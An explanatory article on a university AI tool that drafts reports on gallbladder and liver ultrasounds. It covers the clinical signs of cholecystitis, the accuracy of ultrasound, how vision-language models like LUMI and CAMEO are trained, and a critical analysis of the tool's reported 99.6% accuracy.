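# The CU Anschutz AI tool for reading right upper quadrant ultrasounds

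## What a right upper quadrant ultrasound shows and why it is hard to read

A right upper quadrant (RUQ) ultrasound is a scan of the organs beneath the lower right ribs: the liver, the gallbladder and bile ducts, the right kidney and part of the pancreas. Doctors order it mainly for pain on that side, usually to look for gallstones or acute cholecystitis, a sudden inflammation of the gallbladder that tends to begin when a stone blocks its outlet. In October 2026 the University of Colorado Anschutz School of Medicine announced an AI tool that drafts reports on these scans for a radiologist to check. According to Carlson's *AI Tool Could Help Radiologists Interpret Ultrasounds Faster and More Accurately*, the university built it to save radiologists' time and get urgent patients to treatment sooner. Any such tool is limited first by what the stored images contain, and they don't show one of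 the best-known signs of cholecystitis.

An ultrasound probe sends short pulses of sound into the body, at frequencies far above human hearing, and picks up the echoes. Part of each pulse bounces back wherever it crosses from one kind of tissue into another. The machine converts an echo's delay into depth and its strength into brightness. By sending pulses along many neighboring lines, it builds an image of a flat slice of the body many times a second. Bile returns almost no echo, so a healthy gallbladder looks black and pear-shaped, with a thin bright outline. A stone reflects nearly all the sound, so it appears as a bright spot with a dark stripe behind it. Gas in the loops of bowel next to the gallbladder can also block the view. Doppler mode detects movement from changes in the pitch of the echoes, which helps the operator tell a blood vessel from a bile duct of the same width.

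### From the order to the signed report

A patient arrives in an emergency department with pain under the right ribs. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR–AIUM–SPR–SRU Practice Parameter for the Performance of an Ultrasound Examination*, a US practice guideline without legal force, a physician or other licensed clinician must request the scan and give enough information about symptoms or history to justify it. In a hospital radiology department, a sonographer, a technologist trained in ultrasound, usually does the scan. The radiologist, a physician, interprets the images afterwards and may never meet the patient.

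UT Southwestern's *Ultrasound* (2025), the protocol of a Dallas hospital group, describes the scan almost image by image. The sonographer reviews any earlier imaging, checks the patient's identity, and asks about symptoms and pain medication. Outpatients fast for six to eight hours beforehand, because the gallbladder empties after a meal and is hard to judge when empty. Emergency patients don't get this preparation, and they may need a second scan if gas hides the gallbladder or it has contracted.

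The patient lies on their back and later rolls onto their left side, which shifts the liver, gallbladder and kidney toward the midline, where the ribs block less of the view. A deep breath brings the top of the liver into view. Turning the patient also helps distinguish loose gallstones, which roll to the lowest point, from a stone jammed in the neck of the gallbladder, which doesn't move.

UT Southwestern requires at least 17 still images and four video sweeps of the liver alone. The sonographer then rolls the patient over and repeats the images of the right lobe. She records the gallbladder at its neck, middle and far end (the fundus), lengthwise and crosswise, with a sweep in each direction, and repeats all of this with the patient on the left side. She measures the common bile duct from inner wall to inner wall and takes more images of the pancreas, the right kidney and the main vein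 entering the liver. Then she exports everything to the hospital's image archive, with a note of the relevant history, any pain medication and anything that limited the scan.

The radiologist opens the examination from the archive, compares it with earlier ones, and writes and signs a report. The American College of Radiology calls for a permanent record of the images and an official interpretation in the patient's chart. The radiologist therefore works from images that someone else selected. Video sweeps include tissue that the still images miss, but they can't show a stone that the ultrasound beam never reached.

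Many emergency physicians instead scan the gallbladder themselves at the bedside and act on what they see. They take fewer pictures and look at fewer organs, but the same person holds the probe and interprets the images.

### The signs of an inflamed gallbladder

Gallstones are the easiest sign to recognize because they are bright, cast a clean shadow, and usually move. The American College of Radiology's guidance on choosing a scan, *ACR Appropriateness Criteria Right Upper Quadrant Pain* (2022), puts the accuracy of ultrasound for detecting gallstones at 96%. Readers can still make mistakes, and Taming the SRU's *RUQ Ultrasound*, a teaching page by emergency physicians at the University of Cincinnati, lists several possible sources of error. A polyp can look like a stone, but it casts no shadow and does not roll. Sound bending at the curved edge of the gallbladder leaves a dark stripe much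 like a stone's shadow. A gallbladder packed with stones looks like gas-filled bowel, but the two differ in how sharp the edges of their shadows are.

Finding a stone isn't enough to diagnose acute cholecystitis, however. Up to a tenth of people have gallstones, and by the Cincinnati physicians' figures only about a quarter of those ever feel them. About 95% of patients with acute cholecystitis have stones, but many patients with stones have pain from another cause, so the reader also looks for evidence of inflammation.

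One such piece of evidence is a thick gallbladder wall, which swells when inflamed tissue fills with fluid. The sonographer measures the front wall because sound passing through bile makes the back wall look thicker than it is. The American College of Radiology counts a wall over 3 mm in an adult as abnormal. Taming the SRU treats 3 to 4 mm as equivocal and over 4 mm as thick, so a 3.5 mm wall is abnormal under the first rule but equivocal under the second. Heart failure, fluid in the abdomen and a recent meal also thicken the wall.

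Another sign is a dark rim of fluid around the gallbladder, but in a patient with a fatty, bright liver, a patch of normal tissue beside the gallbladder can look like fluid too. *Improving Diagnosis of Acute Cholecystitis with US* (2024), a review for radiologists, adds subtler findings, including a swollen gallbladder whose far end bulges under pressure, faster blood flow in the artery that feeds the gallbladder, and breaks in its lining.

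The scan is not difficult to read when several of these signs appear together. *Spotting Acute Cholecystitis on POCUS* (Neal and Havryliuk, 2026) shows a textbook case, with a shadowing stone, a front gallbladder wall 5.1 mm thick and a small rim of fluid. It is harder to interpret, for example, a few stones and a 3.5 mm wall in a patient with heart failure who ate an hour ago.

The last sign is tenderness. The sonographer finds the gallbladder on the screen, presses the probe down on it, and asks whether this is where it hurts most. If it is, the patient has a positive sonographic Murphy's sign. UT Southwestern requires the pain to be focal and directly over the fundus, in a patient who is alert and has had no pain medication. The sonographer must also distinguish it from soreness across the whole belly.

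A saved image of the gallbladder looks the same whether the patient winced or felt nothing, so the radiologist knows the result only if the sonographer wrote it down, which does not always happen. Goldstein, Marcelo and colleagues (2025), in *The sonographic Murphy sign*, reviewed the records of 686 adults whom a US military hospital had scanned for abdominal pain, and excluded nine because their records had no note of whether the sign was present. Software that reads stored scans also cannot determine the result without that note.

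### How often the examination is right

Four measures describe how well a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. The two predictive values are closer to what a doctor reading a report wants to know. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who don't.

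Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic performance of ultrasound in acute cholecystitis*, pooled 40 studies with 8,652 patients and arrived at a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 85%. Suppose 100 patients with suspicious pain have the scan, and 20 of them have acute cholecystitis. At those rates the results, in whole patients, look like this:

| | Have cholecystitis | Do not have it | Total | Predictive value |
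|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan positive | 14 | 12 | 26 | 14 of 26 = 54% |
| Scan negative | 6 | 68 | 74 | 68 of 74 = 92% |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 | |
| | Sensitivity: 14 of 20, about 71% before rounding | Specificity: 68 of 80 = 85% | | |

Almost half of the positive scans are false alarms, and six patients with the disease get a negative scan. But the predictive values depend heavily on the assumption that 20 of the 100 patients have the disease. If 60 had it, the positive predictive value would be 88% and the negative predictive value 67%, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Both situations occur in practice. In the military hospital's records, pathologists confirmed acute cholecystitis after 82 of 682 scans, or 12%. The American College of Radiology notes that more than a third of patients whom doctors suspect of having it turn out to have something else, so as many as six in ten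 could have it. An accuracy figure for a human or machine reader is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the patients were ill.

The pooled numbers also combine widely varying results. The College gives ranges of 50% to 100% for sensitivity and 33% to 100% for specificity. It cites two earlier meta-analyses that found higher sensitivity, 88% for studies up to 1990 and 81% for studies up to 2010. It is hard to say whether the drop to 71% reflects the scans or the choice of studies. Huang and colleagues searched specifically for bedside and emergency ultrasound, and they judged more than a quarter of their studies to be at high risk of bias in how researchers picked patients. Most of the studies did not record whether the patients had fasted.

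Researchers judge a test against a reference standard. For cholecystitis, the best one is a pathologist's examination of the gallbladder after surgery, but only patients who have surgery get that. Five of the 40 studies used a radiologist's ultrasound as the sole reference, so someone scanning at the bedside who repeated the radiologist's mistake would be counted as correct. Three more studies used the radiologist's ultrasound alongside other evidence.

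Individual signs are weaker evidence than the whole examination. In the pooled data, stones had a sensitivity of 88% but a specificity of 71%. Fluid around the gallbladder was rare but more specific, with a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 92%. A thick wall had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 84%, and Murphy's sign had a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 75%.

The sources disagree about how strongly a positive Murphy's sign indicates cholecystitis. The College considers its specificity relatively low, but Goldstein and colleagues found a specificity of 92%, with a sensitivity of only 41%. Their figures can be reproduced by counting every patient without a pathologist's diagnosis of cholecystitis as free of it, including those who never had surgery, and every indeterminate sign as negative. Counted that way, pathologists confirmed the disease in 34 of the 85 scans with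 a positive sign (40%). The other 51 may include patients whose cholecystitis settled without surgery. The low sensitivity is the more reliable finding, and it agrees with *Improving Diagnosis of Acute Cholecystitis with US*, which attributes surprisingly low accuracy in practice to overreliance on the sign.

Opioids given for pain make the sign harder to interpret. Goldstein and colleagues' table appears to have two columns transposed. With those corrected, the sign was indeterminate in 42 of 158 scans after opioids and 49 of 524 without them. Radiologists also missed proven cholecystitis more often after opioids (7.9% against 3.0%). Goldstein and colleagues advise holding the opioid until after the scan or waiting at least 30 minutes between the dose and the scan, but the evidence for the 30-minute wait is thin. The miss rate was 8.5% within 30 minutes of the dose and still 7.5% after that,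 and the later increase merely fell short of statistical significance.

Doctors still start with ultrasound because it is quick, uses no radiation, and may reveal a kidney or liver problem that is causing the pain. A nuclear medicine scan, which follows a radioactive tracer into the gallbladder, is more accurate, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 90% in the College's summary. But it takes longer and shows only the bile system. The College recommends ultrasound first for suspected gallbladder disease. For pain of unknown cause, it rates CT with injected contrast as an equal alternative.

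### Differences between operators and between readers

In pooled data, Huang and colleagues found sensitivity and specificity of 71% and 92% when emergency physicians did the scan, 79% and 76% for surgeons, and 68% and 87% for radiologists. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Radiologists often describe ultrasound as operator-dependent, and these results support that less than one might expect, but I would not read them as proof that the operator is irrelevant.

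 The groups come mostly from different studies with different patients, and only three of the 40 studies compared two kinds of operator directly.

The operator's effect is clearer in image quality. Scruggs (2008), in *ED Bedside Ultrasound for Gallstones*, found that 6% of emergency physicians' bedside scans were too poor to interpret, against 1.4% of the scans that ultrasound technologists made for radiologists. Marini, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Testing telediagnostic right upper quadrant abdominal ultrasound in Peru*, gave about eight hours of training to a nurse and a care technician who had never done an ultrasound. The two learned to sweep the probe between landmarks on the skin without looking at the screen. They scanned 144 people at a clinic in Lima and sent the video clips to radiologists in the United States.

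Those radiologists rated 37% of the examinations poor. On the 91 they rated acceptable or better, their judgment of whether the examination was normal matched a Peruvian radiologist's own same-day scan in 95% of cases, and they caught 93% of the gallstones. With the poor scans included, they caught 84% of the gallstones. This is encouraging for remote interpretation, since readers who had only stored clips did well when the clips were good. But none of the patients had acute abdominal symptoms, so the study doesn't show how well this works for acute cholecystitis, where the reader would also want to know about tenderness.

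Readers differ even when the images are identical. *Inter- and intra-observer agreement in ultrasound diagnosis of steatotic liver disease* had a radiologist check 425 stored images from a Chilean study of women with gallstones for fatty liver. The radiologist matched the original technicians' readings only 41% of the time. The kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.12. Two technicians who reviewed 34 of the images had kappas of 0.29 and 0.32. The radiologist unknowingly read the same 34 images twice, and the two readings agreed only moderately. Readers judge fatty liver by shades of gray, and they should disagree less about a stone that casts a shadow. But the report on an RUQ ultrasound also covers the liver, and a radiologist's reading of the liver is an unreliable standard for judging anyone else's.

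### The radiologists' workload

A Yale School of Medicine team counted 38,306 practicing radiologists in the United States in 2022, up 12% from 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Because the population also grew, the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Training positions increased by a third, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, but radiologists take years to train and more of them are leaving. A recent American College of Radiology workforce update put the share who quit practice at 2.5% in 2022, up from 1.1% in 2014.

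Demand is likely to grow as fast as training programs add radiologists. If departures stay at their post-pandemic level, the College's affiliated research institute expects 20.9% more radiologists by 2055, while imaging grows by between 17% (for MRI) and 25% (for CT). The institute had earlier projected slightly more growth in supply, 25.7% from 2023, and had also concluded that the present shortage would persist, as Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage* reported in February 2025. According to a federal forecast from December 2025, the country will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038.

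These figures cover the whole specialty and don't measure how long an RUQ ultrasound waits to be read. Sonographers are also in short supply. According to AuntMinnie's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments*, a survey of 475 radiology managers found that 12.4% of sonography positions were vacant in 2025, down from 16.7% two years earlier. Software that drafts reports might shorten the radiologist's part of the job, but someone still has to perform the scan and ask the patient where it hurts.

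## What the tool does and how a model turns scans into a report

The CU Anschutz tool is a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. In an article the university published on 29 October 2026, Carlson describes it as an "AI agent" that combines ultrasound images with written clinical data. It checks for 16 common diagnoses in the organs the scan covers, estimates the patient's prognosis, drafts a report and suggests next steps. The study behind the tool appeared in *Nature Communications* on 7 September 2026.

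Harrison Bai, a visiting associate professor in the university's radiology department and the study's senior author, says the aim is not to replace physicians. He expects editing a preliminary report to take a radiologist less time than writing one.

Bai moved to Colorado from Johns Hopkins University, according to CU Anschutz's *CU Radiology Welcomes New Faculty* (2025). His faculty profile, CU Anschutz's *Harrison Bai, MD, MS*, lists 29 authors for the ultrasound study. It also lists a 2025 study from his group on a VLM that writes reports on CT scans of the lung arteries and predicts outcomes, so the team has paired reports with prognoses before. In *AI Medical Imaging Lab*, Bai names Johns Hopkins and Brown University as collaborators and describes a partnership with the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers to add the lab's models to the company's software for evaluation and, eventually,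 use in hospitals.

This description of the tool comes from the university's news story for general readers about its own research, not from an engineering document. The explanation below covers how ultrasound VLMs work in general, using examples from systems that other groups have described in detail. The CU Anschutz tool may be designed differently.

Carlson writes that the clinical data come "from the lab," which probably means results such as blood tests. A white blood cell count is useful evidence of inflammation, but the model couldn't use it to determine whether Murphy's sign was positive.

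### From pixels to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. To use an ultrasound image, a VLM has to turn it into lists of the same length, so that the language model can process them alongside the words.

Qwen3-VL, a family of general-purpose VLMs from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because other groups have adapted it to ultrasound. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the model's three parts: a vision encoder, a small network called a merger, and a language model.

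The vision encoder cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and produces a list of numbers for each. It is a transformer, a network that compares every square with every other, so the numbers for one square also reflect what is elsewhere in the image. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a short review, credits transformers with capturing long-range relations that the older convolutional networks miss. Such relations are common in ultrasound. For example, the dark stripe behind a gallstone can run most of the way down the image.

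The merger then compresses each two-by-two block of squares into one token, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 896 by 896 pixels therefore becomes 784 tokens. *VTCBench* (2025), a study of how VLMs handle long documents, gives the same figure for Qwen3-VL. To preserve more of the detail that compression loses, Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model.

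Developers often shrink the images as well. In *Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to ultrasound and called the result LUMI. They capped each image at 112,896 pixels, equivalent to a 336-by-336 square, or about 110 tokens. If a square image of that size shows 15 cm of depth, each pixel covers about 0.45 mm and each token covers a patch of tissue 14 mm wide. The cutoff between a normal and a thick gallbladder wall lies somewhere between 3 mm and 4 mm, which is about seven to nine pixels in such an image.

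The model may not need to measure anything. Sonographers place markers on the image and the scanner usually prints the distance between them on the screen, so a vision-language model that can read small print can copy the number. The report's measurements are then only as accurate as the sonographer's markers. If the gallbladder wall isn't marked, the model has to measure it itself, which is much harder.

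### Many views in one sequence

An RUQ examination has a dozen or more images, and no single one is enough. The usual solution is for the software to place the tokens from all the images one after another, add the tokens of a written instruction, such as a request for a report, and give the language model the whole sequence.

*EchoVLM* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this input for a different ultrasound model. If the images produce M tokens and the instruction has N, and each token is a list of D numbers, the input is a table with M + N rows and D columns. From the language model's first layer onward, the image rows and word rows differ only in their contents and positions. Each layer compares rows with one another, so the model can combine evidence from different views. A bright spot in a lengthwise view of the gallbladder can affect how the model processes a similar spot in the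 crosswise view, and the word "gallbladder" in the instruction can affect how it processes both.

Clinical data can enter the model the same way. A line of text with the patient's age and white cell count becomes a few dozen more rows. This makes it easy to combine scans with written records, but it doesn't ensure that the model weights each correctly.

The maximum sequence length, 4,096 tokens, limits how much of an examination fits. LUMI's examinations average 12.1 images, or about 1,330 tokens, and Yan and colleagues excluded any with more than 32 images. At 110 tokens each, 32 images take up about 3,530 tokens, which leaves fewer than 600 for the instruction and the report.

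Video takes far more tokens than still images. A five-second sweep of the liver at 30 frames a second has 150 frames, and would need about 16,500 tokens if each frame counted as a still image. The base model can accept up to 256,000 tokens, so the sweep would fit, but processing it would take more computation. A model that receives only stills has less information than a radiologist who also has the sweeps.

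### How the model writes

The language model produces the report one token at a time. Given the images and the instruction, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible first one. The software picks one, often simply the most probable, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

p(report) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × p(token 3 | input, tokens 1 and 2) × …

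Training uses the same steps on existing reports. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token the radiologist wrote, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training software then adjusts the model's internal values slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over many reports.

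*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review of medical VLMs, describes the text generator as attending to the image features while it produces each word. This makes the image available at every step, but the review overstates the effect when it says that this keeps the text grounded in the image. The training penalty depends only on whether the words match those in the reference report, so if a model can predict the next word well from the words before it, training puts little pressure on it to use the image.

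Reports can include findings that no image contains, such as Murphy's sign. If 60% of the training reports on patients with stones and a thick wall record a positive Murphy's sign, the model can't determine from the images which patients those are. It gets the lowest average penalty by giving "positive" a probability of 0.6 every time. If the software always picks the most probable word, as She and colleagues' software does in their tests, every such patient gets a draft with a positive Murphy's sign, and four in ten of those drafts are wrong. These errors occur even when the model is working properly, because it reproduces the statistics of its training reports, and the false sentences are as fluent as true ones.

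To produce a list of diagnoses, developers can ask the model about each condition, or they can attach a small extra network that turns the model's internal numbers into one probability per condition. The second approach lets them set a threshold. For example, they could flag every patient with more than a 20% chance of cholecystitis and accept more false alarms. They can produce a prognosis the same way. With either approach, the diagnosis list and the written report can in principle disagree, so testing one doesn't show whether the other is accurate.

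### LUMI and training on whole examinations

Earlier ultrasound VLMs mostly learned from single images with captions, or from a few images of one organ. Yan and colleagues, who work at a Chinese medical AI company and the Technical University of Munich, argued in July 2026 that this departs too far from how hospitals work, where one report covers images of several organs. They therefore trained LUMI on whole examinations, without trying to match each sentence of the report to a particular image.

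Yan and colleagues' dataset has 1,464,461 examinations with 17.7 million images, which several large medical institutions collected between 2014 and 2025. Upper abdominal scans are the largest group, ahead of thyroid, breast, gynecological and male urinary scans. The reports are in Chinese and short, averaging 198 characters. The team removed names and identifying numbers, dropped cases without images or reports, and otherwise left the reports mostly as the hospitals had written them.

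The training recipe is equally simple, with 182,936 steps of eight examinations each, or a single pass through the data. The researchers argue that scale and realistic pairing matter more than clever design, and two of their experiments tested the effect of scale. When they trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the examinations, the results kept improving, with no clear sign of leveling off. When they varied the model's size, four billion parameters did better than two billion, but eight billion brought no substantial further gain.

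A separate language model compared each draft with the radiologist's report, finding by finding, to measure clinical content. Precision is the share of the draft's findings that the radiologist also reported, and recall is the share of the radiologist's findings that the draft included. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). LUMI's average F1 score was 0.705. If precision and recall were equal, about three in ten of the draft's findings would be absent from the radiologist's report, and the draft would miss about three in ten of the radiologist's findings. The two-billion-parameter version scored 0.614.

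LUMI's drafts became fluent much sooner than they became accurate. With a small share of the data, LUMI already scored well on measures of how closely its text resembled the radiologist's, but its F1 score lagged well behind. This makes the drafts harder to check, because fluent text doesn't mean the findings are right.

In one published example, the patient had a fatty liver with several dark lesions, several cysts and some gallbladder polyps. LUMI's draft included all four findings, but it described only one dark lesion. It described the polyps almost exactly as the human report did. It gave the largest cyst the same dimensions as the radiologist, 2.8 by 2.2 by 2.3 cm, but placed it in the right lobe of the liver instead of the left. The scanner had probably printed the dimensions on the image, since a general-purpose model with no special training in ultrasound also gave 2.8 by 2.2 cm.

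In the conclusions, the radiologist called the dark lesions probably benign, with no significant change since the previous examination, while LUMI's draft recommended another ultrasound with injected contrast. This was reasonable based on the images alone, but the earlier scan made it less necessary, and LUMI's input did not include earlier scans. A radiologist who accepted the draft without checking the patient's history might have ordered an unnecessary test.

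Other published examples contain errors that are easy to overlook. LUMI placed a left-sided prostate lesion on the right but copied its size correctly. In a gynecological scan, it added a cyst beside the left ovary that isn't in the human report. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but a radiologist who checks only whether the draft mentions the correct kind of lesion would miss all of these errors.

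Yan and colleagues also warn that LUMI may invent findings when many of an examination's images are missing, because it was trained only on complete sets. A model trained only on examinations with liver, pancreas and kidney views may describe the pancreas even when it receives no images of it. That could matter for the shorter bedside scans in emergency departments.

### Adapting a large model by changing a small part of it

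A VLM like Qwen3-VL starts with general training on enormous amounts of text and images, and ultrasound developers then adapt it. The most direct method, full fine-tuning, adjusts every value in the model. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, explains that this works well but takes a lot of computing resources. For LUMI, Yan and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer.

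Most of a language model's values sit in large tables, or matrices, that transform one list of numbers into another. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 16,777,216 values, and full fine-tuning would adjust all of them. LoRA leaves this matrix, W₀, as it is and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + ABᵀ

A and B are matrices with 4,096 rows and 16 columns each, and ᵀ means that B's rows and columns are swapped before the multiplication. The product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can be added to W₀. Training changes only the 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 values in A and B, less than 1% of the number in W₀.

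The number 16 is the rank. B reduces a list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and A expands those into 4,096 again. The correction can therefore depend on only 16 combinations of the input, however long training goes on. The method assumes that moving from general pictures to ultrasound needs a fairly simple adjustment in each matrix. A higher rank allows a more complex correction but requires proportionally more values, so rank 32 would need 262,144.

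LoRA saves memory as well as computation, because training software stores extra running figures for every value it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts fewer values. The original model stays unchanged, so a developer can keep one copy of it and a small set of corrections for each task.

Yan and colleagues used rank 16 and placed the corrections only in the attention layers of the language model, which compare tokens with one another. Everything else, including the vision encoder, kept its original values. LUMI's training on 1.5 million examinations therefore changed only how the language model uses the encoder's output. If general training left the encoder insensitive to some faint gray texture in the liver, these corrections can't restore the missing information.

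Applying LoRA only to the attention layers may also have reduced the tool's accuracy. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from an AI company, reports that LoRA does worse this way, even if developers raise the rank to match the number of trainable values. Yan and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with the alternative on ultrasound, so the size of any loss is unknown.

### Designs with several specialists

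EchoVLM takes a larger-scale approach to the same problem, using 1.47 million images from 208,941 cases at 15 hospitals, or about seven images per case. The cases cover seven groups of organs, including the liver and kidneys but not the gallbladder.

She and colleagues started from an older Alibaba model, Qwen2-VL, and added new subnetworks called experts to its layers. One expert is an unchanged copy of the original component, kept to preserve general knowledge. A second processes every token and adapts to ultrasound. A small selector network also picks two more experts for each token from a pool, so different experts can process a liver texture and a Doppler signal. The first stage of training changed only the new parts. The second also updated the base model through LoRA, using 1.8 million questions, answers and reports that language models had generated from the hospitals' records with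 templates by medical experts.

Despite its more complex design, EchoVLM repeated a phrase about undilated bile ducts throughout its report on the liver and gallbladder example above. Yan and colleagues chose that example to showcase a competing system, so it is weak evidence of how EchoVLM usually performs. But it shows that a specialized model can fail on an ordinary examination.

In *SMILE*, Ghafoor, Seo and colleagues (2027) divide the task among four models. One describes what is visible in a liver scan, another interprets disease, and a third answers fixed questions about the image. The fourth, the judge, receives their outputs and the scan, discards what the image doesn't support and writes the final text. The first three models use LoRA, which suits the two small datasets, one with 1,183 images and the other covering 286 patients.

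On the first dataset, SMILE scored an F1 of 0.82 for key terms in the report, compared with 0.72 for MedGemma, one of its component models, working alone. SMILE took 74 seconds per case, while MedGemma took 26. The extra time is short compared with the wait for a scan in most hospitals, but it would matter to a radiologist who opens an examination before the draft is ready. On the second dataset, SMILE's accuracy on fixed questions was 48%, compared with 56% for the best single model.

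### Reports that go beyond the saved images

All these systems learn from reports that people wrote for patient care. A radiologist's report may draw on the sonographer's notes, the reason for the scan, an earlier examination or a video sweep. In some countries, the physician who performs the scan also writes the report and saves only a few images. A sentence in the report can therefore be correct about the patient even when no saved image supports it.

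In *Beyond Report Imitation* (October 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced a training method called CAMEO and tried to measure the problem in a public collection of breast, thyroid and liver examinations with two saved images each. They split the reports into single statements and showed a radiologist a selection with the images, but without the labels AI models had already assigned. The radiologist judged 25.2% of the scorable statements to be unsupported by the images.

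That figure is probably not a good estimate for RUQ ultrasound. It comes from 301 judgments by one radiologist, and another might have judged differently. Each case also had only two images, and a dozen or more would support many more statements. But the collection has no gallbladder scans, and a gallbladder report can include a sign that images cannot show. Still, the result shows that the mismatch can be large enough to matter in training.

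An invented RUQ report shows how CAMEO's labels work. Suppose it contains five statements:

| Statement | Evidence in the saved images | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The gallbladder contains a stone with a shadow | A clear lengthwise view | Visible |
| The front wall is 5 mm thick | A view with the measurement marked | Visible |
| The bile duct is not dilated | Only part of the duct is in view | Partly visible |
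| Murphy's sign is positive | None | Unsupported |
| There is no change since last year | None | Unsupported |

Yang and colleagues define coverage as the number of visible statements divided by the number of scorable ones, which here is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. They leave statements labeled "excluded" out of the calculation. A claim that something is absent can also count as visible. "No stones" does if the images show enough of the gallbladder to check, and otherwise it is unsupported.

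### Training only on visible findings

Labeling thousands of reports by hand would take radiologists a long time, so Yang and colleagues used AI models instead. Two models independently label each statement and note which image supports it, and a third settles disagreements. The labels matched the radiologist's judgment 78.9% of the time, counting full and partial support as the same. About one label in five was therefore wrong by that standard, so some unsupported statements must have stayed in the training data and some supported ones must have been removed.

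Only visible statements become findings that the model should report outright. Partly visible ones serve as examples of cautious wording, and unsupported ones as examples of what to decline. This produced 17,670 training items from 5,890 cases. The model has to write short reports and also answer whether a given statement is visible, which of the two images supports it, how the images work together, and whether a claim goes beyond what they show.

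In the last stage of training, Yang and colleagues used 21,869 pairs of reports, each with a better and a worse version. The worse one contains a realistic mistake, such as a missing lesion, a dark area described as bright, a finding from the wrong image, or a stock sentence about a normal organ that isn't in view. Some of the worse reports are merely too cautious and leave out visible findings. Training raises the probability of the better report relative to the worse one, with the change measured against a frozen copy of the model.

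Their step-by-step comparison makes it possible to see which part of this helped. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines omissions, false statements and unsupported additions, with the most weight on omissions:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Base medical model | 49.2 |
| After general ultrasound training | 55.7 |
| Then on the original reports | 61.3 |
| Or instead on the filtered reports | 63.0 |
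| Or instead on filtered reports and questions about the images | 71.4 |
| The same, followed by pairs of better and worse reports | 74.2 |

Filtering the reports added less than two points over training on the originals. The gain was much larger when the model also had to answer questions about which image supported what. With unsupported sentences removed, training no longer rewards guessing, but it still gives the model little practice in connecting words with a particular image.

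The score favors CAMEO somewhat because the test compares each report with statements filtered by the same method that produced the training data. However, in a small comparison, a radiologist who did not see those statements also rated CAMEO's reports above its competitors'. CAMEO scored 90.5 for avoiding unsupported additions but only 56.4 for avoiding omissions, so it left out much of what the images showed. In a draft report for suspected cholecystitis, omitting a rim of fluid could do more harm than including an unnecessary sentence about the pancreas.

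Leaving out everything the images can't confirm also reduces the time the tool saves. A referring doctor wants to know about Murphy's sign and any change since the last scan, so if the draft omits them, the radiologist has to add them. The alternative is to give the model this information as text, from the sonographer's worksheet and the previous report, and train the model to use it.

The written clinical data in the CU Anschutz tool could serve that purpose, depending on what they contain. But if a note mentions known gallstones, a model can report them correctly without using the scan. To find out whether the images contribute anything, developers would need to run the same cases with the text alone, with the images alone, and with both.

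## Accuracy measured on stored examinations

According to Carlson, the CU Anschutz team tested its tool on roughly 11,000 stored examinations from Stanford, Colorado and Johns Hopkins. Reviewers checked a sample of 100 reports and found the tool's diagnoses correct 99.6% of the time. Carlson does not break down the results by diagnosis or hospital.

In this kind of test, researchers run a model on scans from ordinary hospital care and compare its output with an existing answer or one that experts supply afterwards. This puts no patient at risk and can cover thousands of cases. But the 99.6% figure comes from the 100 reviewed reports, less than 1% of the examinations, so the size of the full collection doesn't make it more precise.

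### Six or seven errors in 1,600

The 99.6% figure can't be a share of the 100 reports, because that would be a whole percentage. The tool checks for 16 diagnoses, so, judging from the published numbers, the reviewers may have marked each diagnosis as right or wrong in every report. That would give 1,600 judgments, and six or seven errors would round to 99.6%.

The same percentage could also come from one mistake among about 250 diagnoses, if the reviewers graded only the diagnoses that the reports named, at two or three per report. That would be a more lenient test, because a disease the tool failed to mention wouldn't count as a mistake.

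If the result covers 1,600 judgments, 16 for each of 100 patients, the correct answers are mostly "absent". A patient with pain under the right ribs might have one or two of the 16 conditions. Suppose the 100 patients had 150 conditions in total. A program that always answered "absent", without opening an image, would make 150 errors and be right in 1,450 of 1,600 judgments, or about 91%. Seven errors is far better than that, but the baseline for comparison is about 91% accuracy rather than zero.

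The total also doesn't depend on which diagnoses the errors affect. Suppose 10 of the 100 patients had acute cholecystitis and the tool made seven errors:

| Where the seven errors fall | Sensitivity for cholecystitis | Specificity for cholecystitis | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are missed cases of cholecystitis | 3 of 10 = 30% | 90 of 90 = 100% | 99.6% |
| All are false alarms for cholecystitis | 10 of 10 = 100% | 83 of 90 = 92% | 99.6% |
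| All concern other diagnoses | 10 of 10 = 100% | 90 of 90 = 100% | 99.6% |

The top row is a deliberately bad case, and nothing suggests that it happened. But errors are rarely spread evenly, since a large gallstone is much easier to recognize than early inflammation. The overall score is the same for the top and bottom rows.

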